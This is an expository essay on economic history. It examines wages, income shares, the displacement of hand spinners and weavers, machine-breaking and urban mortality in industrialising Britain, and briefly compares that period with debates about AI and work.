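Some contemporaries tried to list every class in the country, with the number of families in each and their typical income. Historians call these lists *social tables*, and can use them to estimate labour's share without dividing a wage index by an output index. Allen's *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution* (2019) analyses tables for England from 1688 to 1867. These are his income shares, in per cent, as Crafts reports them.

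| Share of income | 1759 | 1798 | 1846 | 1867 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 59.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 |
| Capital | 14.3 | 25.4 | 33.2 | 38.6 |
| Land | 26.6 | 18.0 | 10.2 | 6.3 |

Labour's share fell by only four percentage points in 108 years, and was the same in 1846 as in 1798. Most of capital's gain came from landowners. Allen's later evidence is thus closer to Crafts's account than to Allen's own 2009 estimates. However, the tables cover only single years, so they could miss a fall that began after 1798 and was reversed before 1846. Their compilers also had to guess many incomes.

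The lower middle class grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 (253,000) to 15.4% in 1846 (649,000), while workers' families made up about 61% in both years. Crafts connects the growth of the lower middle class with the spread of new tasks.

Inequality among earners can grow even when labour's share of income is stable. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, concludes that wage inequality increased between 1770 and 1840 while the average real wage stayed flat. In 2009 Allen assumed that average earnings, including those of salaried staff and the self-employed, stayed 14% above manual workers' earnings throughout, and Crafts's formula applies the growth of manual wages to all labour income. If clerks' and managers' earnings grew faster than manual workers', both men underestimated labour's later share, and manual workers received a smaller part of it.

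### Population, war and the price of food

Even if labour's share held up, real wages grew slowly, and rapid population growth is a strong candidate for the reason. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated how far a larger population lowered wages in England between 1250 and 1870. Their simplest model is:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

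α measures how much each worker's pay falls as more people share the same land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it using the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s and found an α of 0.70, so 1% more workers would lower wages by about 0.7% if productivity stayed the same.

In 1630 English wages and population were almost exactly what they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown in between. After that, population rose without the fall in wages that the earlier relationship between the two implied. In a fuller model, productivity grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860, but population growth cancelled out much of the gain in wages. In Clark's wage series for building labourers, pay fell slightly between 1730 and 1800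 even though productivity was rising. With Feinstein's or Allen's data, the pause in wage growth lasts a few decades longer.

Allen agrees with Bouscasse and colleagues that population growth held wages down, but they differ on what ended the pause. In Allen's model, capital eventually catches up with productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on coal. Land limits how much energy people, draught animals and firewood can supply, because people and animals must eat and trees must grow. Coal removed much of this limit. Its use in England and Wales rose from 141 petajoules in 1750 to 1,689 in 1850, by which time it supplied over 90% of all energy.

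Bouscasse and colleagues represent the change by letting the weight of land in production fall from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860. By their equations, a 10% rise in population would have cut wages by 6.5% before industrialisation but by only about 4% in 1860, if productivity and the return on capital stayed the same. The model explains the path of wages better than the division of income. Its weight for labour before industrialisation is only 0.23, while labour's share of income was about 60%, and the researchers warn that the weights need not match income shares.

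Crafts also considers the slow growth of wages a fairly good result for the time. Earlier studies suggest that England's pre-industrial economy could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820, the population grew by 1.13% a year. In the pre-industrial economy, growth that fast would have reduced real wages by about 25%, but the consumption wage rose by 12%.

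Other historians attribute these wage trends to events that had little to do with machines. Bad harvests and the wars with France raised food prices around 1800. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. After 1870, cheap American grain lowered the price of wheat and so raised real wages. Allen regards these events as secondary because his model reproduces both the stagnation and the later rise without them.

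That evidence is weaker than it sounds because Allen's model contains only one good. Food cannot become more expensive relative to manufactures, and the consumption wage and the product wage are the same, so the model cannot measure how much high grain prices cost workers. Allen acknowledges that its errors grow after 1860, when Britain traded and invested much more abroad. But it still fits those years well enough to suggest that American grain was not the main reason for the later rise in wages.

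Crafts's figures allow a rough check on how much the repeal of the Corn Laws contributed to wage growth in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1850 the consumption wage rose by 17% and the product wage by 18%. If cheaper food had caused most of the improvement, the consumption wage should have grown faster than the product wage, since food was a larger part of workers' spending than of national output. Repeal may have helped, but most of the gain seems to have come from higher pay relative to prices in general. None of these accounts gives much weight to workers' weak bargaining power, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasise.

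### When labour was scarce

Wages also influenced which machines employers bought. Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive and its coal cheap, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. The historian Joel Mokyr gives more credit to Britain's many skilled mechanics. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) tested both ideas with evidence from English farms during the wars with France.

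The wars created a sudden shortage of men. *Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy grew from about 16,000 sailors to about 150,000, and that at the peak the army and navy together took the equivalent of 10 to 14% of adult male workers. Voth and colleagues traced the home districts of more than 45,000 recruits and found nearly 4,900 farm machines in newspaper advertisements for farm sales. They distinguished machines that replaced labour, such as threshers and horse rakes, from machines such as turnip cutters, which produced more fodder but needed extra workers.

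The navy may have recruited most heavily in places that were already unusual, which would bias a simple comparison, so Voth and colleagues used the depth of the sea as an instrumental variable. Large warships usually anchored in water 10 to 15 metres deep and sent small boats ashore to take recruits, often by force. Among places equally far from the shore, those near deep water lost more men to the navy. Distance to deep water did not predict recruitment by the army, which did not need anchorages.

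Smith gives the example of two parishes in north-east England that were similar in size and economy in 1801. Lesbury faced the deep North Sea, and North Ferriby lay on the shallow Humber estuary. The navy recruited in Lesbury, which later had four labour-saving machines to North Ferriby's one. Across the coastal districts, a one-standard-deviation increase in naval recruitment raised the number of labour-saving machines by 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. It did not noticeably increase the number of other farm machines.

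The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a 2022 version of the study, Voth and colleagues found an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations in a simple comparison across England and Wales, before allowing for other differences between places. They attribute most of the shortfall from their larger estimate to incomplete records. They had crew lists for about a third of the navy's ships, and only 30% of the sailors' entries gave a place of origin precisely enough to use. Random errors of this kind usually make a simple comparison underestimate the effect. The direction of the effect is more certain, especially since turnip cutters and similar machines show no such pattern.

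Evidence also supports Mokyr's explanation. The response to labour shortages appears to have been stronger where more young men had trained as mechanics before the wars. Where counties had adopted more threshing machines, the ones they later entered in the Royal Agricultural Society's competitions were also more productive. Farmers seem to have needed both a reason to save labour and someone nearby who could build and repair the machines.

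Farm workers earned higher wages because of the shortage, but the threshing machines adopted during the wars remained after the men came home. Smith reports that farm wages roughly doubled between 1790 and 1811 while living costs rose by 64%, which implies a real gain of about 22%. By contrast, Crafts's national consumption wage barely changed between 1790 and 1810. Threshing had provided about half of all work on English farms from November to March, and a witness from Burnham in Buckinghamshire told the Poor Law Commission in 1832 that a machine could do ten months' threshing in two. Workers also left farming faster in districts that had adopted more machines during the wars.

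### The comparison with artificial intelligence

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey uses the pause in wage growth as a warning about artificial intelligence in *The Technology Trap* (2019). In Crafts's summary of the argument, industrialists took most of the gains for decades while wages stagnated and capital's share of income doubled. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also cite the long wait for wages to rise. In their theory, automation first displaces workers, then growth and new tasks raise the demand for labour again, though the adjustment may be slow.

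Crafts thinks it is misguided to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. People worry that AI will raise productivity quickly while labour's share of income falls, and he finds that Britain experienced neither. Before 1830, total factor productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. Crafts's published version of 2022 still concludes that economists seeking a case of rapid labour-saving progress that badly hurt labour's share "must look elsewhere".

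Crafts also objects to the figures Frey took from Allen, in which output per worker rose 3.8 times as much as wages between 1780 and 1840. Crafts puts the ratio at 1.6 counting from 1770, and his figures give 1.8 counting from 1780. With either starting year, the gap is much smaller than Frey supposed.

The evidence favours Crafts on labour's share, since Clark's estimates and Allen's own social tables support his view. Frey's concern about a long wait still partly holds, because Crafts also finds that workers' purchasing power rose by only 12% in the fifty years after 1770, even though employers did not take a growing share of income at labour's expense. If population growth was the main cause of this slow rise, as Bouscasse and colleagues argue, the period is a poor guide to how automation affects wages.

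The 2026 research on labour scarcity has prompted a more hopeful comparison with ageing societies. Caprettini told Smith that a shortage of workers in these societies should raise wages and encourage employers to adopt new technology. In wartime, farmers likewise bought machines because they could not find enough men. Frey worries instead about machines that replace people who are still looking for work. Crafts accepts that this happened in Britain too, and that mechanisation devastated some workers, most notoriously the hand-loom weavers, while labour's share of national income held steady.

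## Spinners and hand-loom weavers

Spinning machines made hand-loom weavers prosperous in the late eighteenth century, and the power loom later destroyed their trade. The two main steps in making cotton cloth are spinning, which twists raw cotton into yarn, and weaving, which interlaces the yarn on a loom. Until the 1770s people did both by hand, usually at home.

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century, according to figures cited in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Samuel Crompton's mule, which spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A mule with 100 spindles took about 1,000 hours around 1790, and mules powered by water or steam took about 300 hours around 1795.

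The starting figure of 50,000 hours per 100 pounds is probably too high for ordinary yarn. Humphries and Schneider's *Losing the Thread* discusses a test in which Thomas Jefferson recorded the output of experienced spinners he enslaved. They averaged half a pound of cotton yarn a day and worked 12 to 14 hours a day for much of the year, so 100 pounds would have taken roughly 2,400 to 2,800 hours. But their yarn was coarse, and a pound of fine yarn contains far more thread, so the 50,000 hours may refer to very fine work. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

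### The women who lost hand spinning

Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8% of the population. Nearly all were women and children, and they spun wool and flax as well as cotton. The economic historian Joyce Burnette notes that one hand-loom weaver could use the yarn from as many as ten spinners.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, mainly Arthur Young's travel surveys from around 1770 and parishes' replies to an 1834 government inquiry into poor relief. In places covered by both the surveys and the inquiry, women could find work around 1770, and only one place reported that it was scarce or irregular. More than 40% of these places had spinning around 1770, but none did by 1834. By then, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.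 Of all 1,563 parishes that replied in 1834, 14% had no work for women.

These replies cannot isolate the effect of the machines, because farmers also needed fewer women in the fields by then. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning even though the inquiry had not asked about it. The replies are also evidence against the view that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure.

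The new mills offered few of these women a job. Hand spinners had lived all over the country, while the mills clustered first beside fast rivers and later in the northern towns. Mill pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had typically earned. But as Humphries and Schneider (2018) point out in *Stranded spinsters*, a farm labourer's wife in the south could not move to Lancashire without her family, and early mills had little work for her husband. Even in 1851, textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in the jobs that had replaced hand spinning, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

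Acemoglu and Johnson are more optimistic about this first stage and think that growing demand for weavers absorbed many of the displaced spinners. That may have happened in Lancashire, but it could not have happened across the whole country, because cotton hand-loom weaving gained about 132,000 workers between 1788 and 1820, far fewer than the number of women and children who had once spun. Many families came to depend on a man's wage before men earned enough to support a family, and Humphries and Schneider see this as one reason spending on poor relief soared.

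Historians also dispute how much the spinners had earned. Robert Allen argues, partly from spinners' pay, that expensive labour made British machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider collected over 4,000 observations of daily earnings and found that pay was low and did not surge before the great spinning inventions of the 1760s and 1770s. Allen (2020) replied in *Spinning their wheels* that their data have little value for understanding the incentive to mechanise, and offered new evidence for his own estimates. He thinks that many of the recorded spinners worked part time, and that a strong, hardworking spinner could spin about a pound of yarn a day and earn eight pence.

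Humphries and Schneider recalculated one of Allen's new sources, in which a weaver used 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days and needed three helpers. If half of the helpers' work was spinning, each spinner produced 12 ÷ (14 × 1.5) = 0.57 pounds a day. They point out that employers paid by the pound, so yarn from a slow or part-time spinner cost no more than yarn from a fast one. The rate per pound also shows no upward trend before the inventions.

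This is strong evidence against the idea that a rise in spinners' pay prompted the inventions. It doesn't show whether spinning was more expensive in Britain than in France or India, which would require equally good records from those countries. For the families, the dispute matters less than it seems. Allen assumes that a typical spinner worked about 100 days a year, earning 800 pence at eight pence a day. A woman who earned four pence a day for 200 days would have lost the same amount when the work disappeared.

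### The weavers' golden age and decline

Cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment, so thousands of people took it up. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned up to 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week. The table gives Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the years that followed, with weekly pay in old pence (d).

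| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Weavers' pay | Cotton factory workers | Factory pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 90,000 | 121d | almost none |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 107,000 | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 126,000 | 124d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | 75d | – | – | over 100,000 by 1833 |

Weavers' money wages fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820. Over the same years, factory workers' money wages rose by 2% but their real wages fell by about 10%, which implies that prices rose by roughly 14%. Weavers' real wages therefore fell by about 64%. By 1820 they were about a quarter of their golden-age level.

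A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the fall in weavers' incomes by the food they could buy. Between 1797 and 1804, a weaver's weekly income could buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–25 the average was 103 pounds. Potatoes dominate this odd average, but its 63% fall is close to that in the wage series.

The wage figures are rough. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so earnings varied widely, and weavers petitioning Parliament had reason to exaggerate their distress. But many worked longer as rates fell, by some accounts 14 to 16 hours a day in the 1830s, so weekly earnings understate the fall in hourly pay.

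Many weavers stayed at their hand looms even when mills paid more. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed that mill work would have meant giving up setting their own hours and working among their families, to keep fixed hours under an overseer. But the mills had few jobs for grown men anyway. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce, and before the 1820s factory employment grew too slowly to take in many weavers.

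### How much the power loom explains

*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes the collapse of weavers' wages to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. It comes from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, but the loom counts in their own paper make that explanation hard to accept for the early years.

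In 1813 Britain had one power loom for every 88 hand-loom weavers, and in the previous decade a power loom was barely faster than a hand loom. Yet pay was already falling. Acemoglu and Johnson put average pay across weavers and factory workers at 200d in 1806, 150d in 1815 and 108d in 1820. Since factory pay stayed near 120d, weavers must have earned roughly 165d in 1815. About half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had happened by 1815, when power looms were still rare.

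The power loom better explains what happened to weavers' pay later. By the mid-1820s, a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom. Even at that speed, the 14,150 power looms of 1820 would have done the work of only about 106,000 hand weavers. The 100,000 power looms of 1833 could do the work of 750,000, three times as many hand weavers as there were. Weavers' pay might have recovered from its early fall without the power loom, but it could not recover against that competition.

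Easy entry into hand-loom weaving probably caused much of the early fall in weavers' pay. The number of weavers grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820, while their pay more than halved. A lack of demand for their cloth alone should have shrunk the trade, but it grew because people with few other options kept joining it. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, the power loom was still at an early stage when 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, so machinery cannot explain their distress.

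Migration and the end of the war with France increased the number of people looking for work. Irish immigrants competed for jobs in linen weaving with cotton weavers who had moved into it after the power loom reached their own trade. As a result, *The Industrial Revolution* notes, linen weavers' pay suffered before anyone had applied the power loom to linen. Large numbers of soldiers and sailors also came home after the peace of 1815, and some presumably took up weaving, though it is hard to say how many. In two Lancashire towns, the earnings of a weaving family of six halved between 1814 and 1819, but power looms were multiplying in the same years, so the timing alone cannot separate their effect from that of the extra workers.

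Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that high earnings during the golden age of the 1790s made it more profitable to replace weavers. Even a fairly inefficient power loom could therefore find buyers, so inventors could develop one more cheaply. High wages may thus have encouraged them to develop the loom, but the later fall in pay may have delayed its adoption. A loom that saved half a weaver's weekly work was worth 120d a week to an employer in 1806 but only about 50d in 1820. In the older history too, low pay held back the power loom because hand-woven cloth had become so cheap.

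Trade slumps also hurt weavers after the loom had spread. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* places the April 1826 weavers' uprising in east Lancashire after a financial crisis that had led to a depression, which hit cotton particularly hard.

A trade can also decline without ruining the people already in it. Vipond's study of English bootmaking (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, 2026) used more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. As bootmaking mechanised, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. Established bootmakers rarely lost their work, because the craft shrank mainly as young men stopped entering it. In weaving, by contrast, people kept entering the trade for years after pay had begun to fall.

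### Machine-breaking

Textile workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, but protests against the machines soon died down in the cotton industry. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians John and Barbara Hammond, who attributed this to the new jobs in weaving. The best statistical evidence that having other jobs available reduces such protests comes from farming. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, farm labourers and village craftsmen burned property and smashed threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

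In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for threshing machines and compared their locations with those of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without. But farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrumental variable. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and, in 1830–32, fewer riots, though before 1830 they had no less unrest than other parishes.

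By this method, one additional machine led to about 6.4 more riots. That estimate cannot be literally correct. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines would account for 6.4 × 0.062 = 0.40 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that occurred. The records probably omit most machines. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertised one, so each recorded machine probably represents several real ones. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the evidence for how many riots each machine caused.

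The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, where labourers could more easily leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, so labourers had lost the grazing for a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller samples.

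### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of the time, at first expected machines to benefit workers. In 1817 he rejected John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and wrote that his opinion had changed considerably.

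Ricardo explained the danger with an example. A capitalist owns £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. He spends the other £13,000 on wages each year. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, so he makes a profit of £2,000, which he spends on himself. One year he has half his workers build a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Next year |
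|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | – | £7,500 | – |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year, the owner has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is as rich as before, but the money available to pay workers has fallen by 58%. A machine that benefits the owner can therefore harm his workers, and he has no financial reason to avoid building it.

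The result depends on how the capitalist pays for the machine. If he had bought it with saved profits, the wage fund could have stayed at £13,000. Ricardo may also have thought the harm was temporary. Acemoglu and Johnson mention Joel Mokyr's reading that Ricardo expected higher productivity to increase saving and, eventually, demand for labour.

They think the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, the year soldiers broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 in Manchester in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The timing fits, but nobody has found a statement by Ricardo giving this as his reason, and several historians have noticed that the new chapter closely resembles Barton's argument.

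### New tasks and bargaining power

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to explain why higher productivity does not always raise wages. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the *marginal product* of labour. Automation can raise output per worker while lowering marginal product. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and a mill then makes 150 pieces with two attendants. Output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 75. But if the two attendants can handle all the looms, a third would add no output, so the mill has no reason to hire one.

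Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers usually share in the gains from new technology only when the economy needs more labour somewhere, above all for new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim part of the profit. Mechanical spinning increased the need for weavers, which raised their pay. The power loom had no such effect, because machines already did most of the spinning. New tasks became important only with the railways from the 1830s, and became widespread after about 1850, when industry hired more people for design, repair and clerical work.

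Workers had little bargaining power throughout the weavers' decline. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. Mill owners often agreed not to hire people who had quit another local employer. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that even cotton factory workers, whose machines kept improving, gained little in real pay between about 1820 and 1850.

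The case for new tasks seems stronger than the case for bargaining power. Economy-wide real wages began to rise steadily in the mid- or late 1830s, before most working men could vote. Competition among mill owners could also explain slow wage growth in the mills, because it lowered the price of cloth and so passed some of the gain to buyers. Weak bargaining power may well have made matters worse, but it is impossible to tell by how much from the weavers alone, without a comparison with similar workers who had strong unions.

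Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that the outcome of artificial intelligence depends on choices about how employers use it. Firms could use AI mainly to replace people and watch those who remain, which would reduce the demand for labour and shift power to managers. Or they could use it to give workers better information, so that workers can take on tasks that were beyond them. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, Johnson compares this to the rise of nurse practitioners in the United States, who do work that once required a doctor. In the same article, the economist Anton Korinek doubts that new tasks would protect workers from an AI that could do any cognitive task, since it could do the new tasks as well.

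Humphries and Schneider instead conclude from the spinners' experience that the people who lose most may be part-time workers whose earnings nobody counts and whose unemployment is hidden within their families.

### Cheaper cloth and work elsewhere

Weavers and spinners were a minority, and other poor people bought the cloth. If a family spends a tenth of its income on cotton goods and their price halves, its cost of living falls by 5%. Twenty such families together save as much as the entire income of one equally poor family. A technology that ruins one household in fifty could therefore leave the poor as a group better off, although the buyers did not compensate the weavers.

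Acemoglu and Johnson accept that cotton clothing became cheaper but reply that clothes took up only a small part of workers' spending. Britain also sold much of its cloth abroad, and cotton goods made up 42% of its exports by 1814–16.

Employment grew in many other trades, and Acemoglu and Johnson find no mass unemployment overall. But the new jobs seldom paid much more than the old ones. Even in coal mining, which was expanding quickly, a miner earned the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800. Kelly and colleagues, whose work Acemoglu and Johnson discuss, are more optimistic. They estimate that real farm wages, adjusted for changes in each county's population, rose by 8 to 13% between 1770 and 1833, depending on the price index. By 1860 farm pay had risen more in the north, where industry was growing, than in the south, where many former spinners had no mill within reach.

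## Death rates and body height in industrial towns

Wages were higher in industrial towns than in the countryside, but people died younger there. Around 1840, life expectancy at birth in Liverpool was about 28 years, twelve fewer than the average for England and Wales. Historians agree that death rates in the towns were high, but disagree about whether industry had raised them and why so many of the dead were small children.

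### Life expectancy in town and country

English life expectancy was 37 to 40 years in the early seventeenth century and reached its lowest point between about 1650 and 1750. It then recovered, rising by 5 years between 1760 and 1800, when the first cotton mills were opening. It barely changed from about 1820 to 1870 and has risen almost continuously since. The table shows life expectancy at birth in years, as compiled by Davenport (2021) in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*. In the first row, the figures for London and for England and Wales cover 1841–50.

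| Period | England and Wales | London | Bristol | Birmingham | Sheffield | Leeds | Manchester | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–44 | 40.4 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| 1851–60 | 41.1 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 30.3 |
| 1861–70 | 41.2 | 37.7 | 39.4 | 37.5 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 32.3 | 28.7 |
| 1871–80 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 34.9 | 33.4 |
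| 1881–90 | 45.3 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 37.3 | 35.4 |
| 1891–1900 | 46.1 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 41.9 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 38.3 | 37.5 |

These figures cover whole cities, including their suburbs. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, reports a rise from 27 to 30 years in Liverpool's central district over the same six decades, so people there gained much less than the table suggests.

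Young children suffered most. In central Liverpool in 1838–44, 236 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, and 301 of every 1,000 one-year-olds died before they turned five. At those rates, 47% of children died before their fifth birthday (0.236 + 0.764 × 0.301 = 0.466). In the rural Devon districts around Crediton, the figure was 17%.

But towns had been even deadlier before the factories came. London's Quakers, a fairly prosperous group who kept unusually good records, had a life expectancy of only 21 years in the first half of the eighteenth century. Between 1675 and 1749, market towns of 2,000 to 3,000 people lost 21 to 27% of their babies in the first year. Liverpool lost 24% in the 1850s, when it had at least 300,000 inhabitants. Some continental cities with less industry also had higher infant death rates than English cities. In the 1860s about 40% of babies died in Munich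 and 27% in Stockholm, against 21% in Liverpool. Davenport thinks breastfeeding protected English babies, because diarrhoeal disease killed mainly those who had been weaned.

The demographer Robert Woods concluded that because national life expectancy was flat between 1820 and 1870, conditions must have improved somewhere, since urban growth alone would have lowered the average. For example, if life expectancy is 42 years in the country and 30 in towns, the average falls from 38.4 to 36 years when the urban share of the population grows from 30% to 50%, roughly the change in England between 1801 and 1851. A family that moved from a village to central Liverpool still faced worse health conditions there.

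Migration also distorts the comparison of urban and rural death rates for young adults. Doctors attributed over 40% of deaths at ages 15 to 34 in the 1850s to tuberculosis of the lungs, which took months or years to kill. Healthy young people moved to London, and many who fell ill there seem to have gone home to die. Recorded tuberculosis deaths among young women were therefore surprisingly low in London and very high in the rural counties around it. Urban death rates probably understate the danger of town life at these ages.

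### Did towns become deadlier after 1820?

The best-known evidence that industrial growth damaged health comes from Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*. They estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and that lasting improvement began only in the 1870s. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that fast-growing towns lacked experienced administrations and that the shopkeepers and small employers who gained the vote in the 1830s did not want to pay for drains, housing or vaccination. In his view, this changed after working-class men gained the vote in the late 1860s.

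Davenport's 2020 article shows that the estimated fall in life expectancy rested on little data. Szreter and Mooney had figures only from Glasgow for the 1830s, and for the 1840s they used official life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool table gave a life expectancy of 25.7 years, based on deaths in 1841 alone. The Manchester table gave 25.3 years, but it left out the healthier rural edge of the district, which the figures for later decades included. Using seven years of deaths and the same boundaries throughout, Davenport got 27 years for Liverpool and 28 for Manchester. The average for seven large towns was 33 years in 1838–44, and still 33 in the 1850s and 1860s.

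This is good evidence against a crisis that peaked in the 1840s and then eased. It cannot rule out a fall between the 1820s and the 1830s, because no comparable figures exist for large English towns before 1838. Davenport therefore studied eight smaller places whose parish registers historians had already used to reconstruct families. She compared them with the registration districts around them, for which official figures begin in 1838. The table gives deaths between the first and fifth birthdays per 1,000 children who reached age one.

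| Parish | Type | 1825–37 | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morchard Bishop | Farming | 48 | 86 | 73 | 54 |
| Ash | Farming | 78 | 81 | 90 | 54 |
| Bottesford | Mixed | 57 | 90 | 82 | 57 |
| Odiham | Mixed | 65 | 74 | 76 | 58 |
| Dawlish | Market town | 85 | 103 | 105 | 65 |
| Banbury | Market town | 107 | 103 | 99 | 49 |
| Gedling | Industrial village | 82 | 112 | 117 | 85 |
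| Shepshed | Industrial village | 85 | 119 | 112 | 71 |

The average rose from 76 to 96, with the largest increase in Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon. Part of the increase could come from the switch to larger districts. Gedling's district, for example, included part of Nottingham. But most of the other districts were about as densely populated as their parishes, and the average still rises by a quarter without Gedling. A general change in record-keeping is also unlikely to be the cause, because only the rate for ages one to four jumps between the old and new national series, while the rates for babies, older children and young adults fit together well.

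Small children also died in greater numbers in Paris, Marseille, Stockholm and rural Sweden in the middle decades of the century. Stockholm was hardly growing at the time, so a rush of people into new factories cannot explain the deaths there. In Quebec, however, death rates seem to have fallen even though its towns were growing very quickly.

### Scarlet fever or bad government

Davenport's main explanation is scarlet fever, an infection caused by streptococcus bacteria. Doctors treated many cases in the first three decades of the century but saw few deaths. In the 1830s severe epidemics broke out in British and American cities, and by the 1850s scarlet fever was the leading cause of death among English children aged one to nine. If the bacteria had become more dangerous, more children would have died in well-run towns and remote villages too. Szreter's explanation instead implies that the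 extra deaths were concentrated in badly governed towns and came largely from diseases of poor sanitation, especially among children aged three months to two years.

By a rough calculation, scarlet fever can explain only part of the rise in deaths at ages one to four. Around 1840 it caused 7 to 9% of deaths at these ages in Manchester, Glasgow and Perth. At that share, it would account for 7 or 8 of the 96 deaths per 1,000 in Davenport's eight districts, where the total had risen by 20. In the 1850s its share across England and Wales was 13%. That would be about 13 deaths per 1,000, when the total was 23 higher than before 1838. Even if scarlet fever had previously killed no one, it would explain somewhat over a third of the increase at first and more than half later. Davenport acknowledges that other causes probably contributed, including the Irish famine, which drove many desperately ill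 refugees to Liverpool in 1846–47.

Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*, objected that scarlet fever came too late. They found no significant recorded effect before the 1840s and the worst effects only from the 1850s. The disease remained severe through the 1870s and declined sharply in 1880–85, about a decade after urban death rates had begun to fall. Davenport (2021), in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, answered with new evidence that scarlet fever was already a major killer of children by the late 1830s, in the countryside as well as in towns. She also repeated the life expectancy calculation with Szreter and Mooney's method and still found no dramatic drop in life expectancy.

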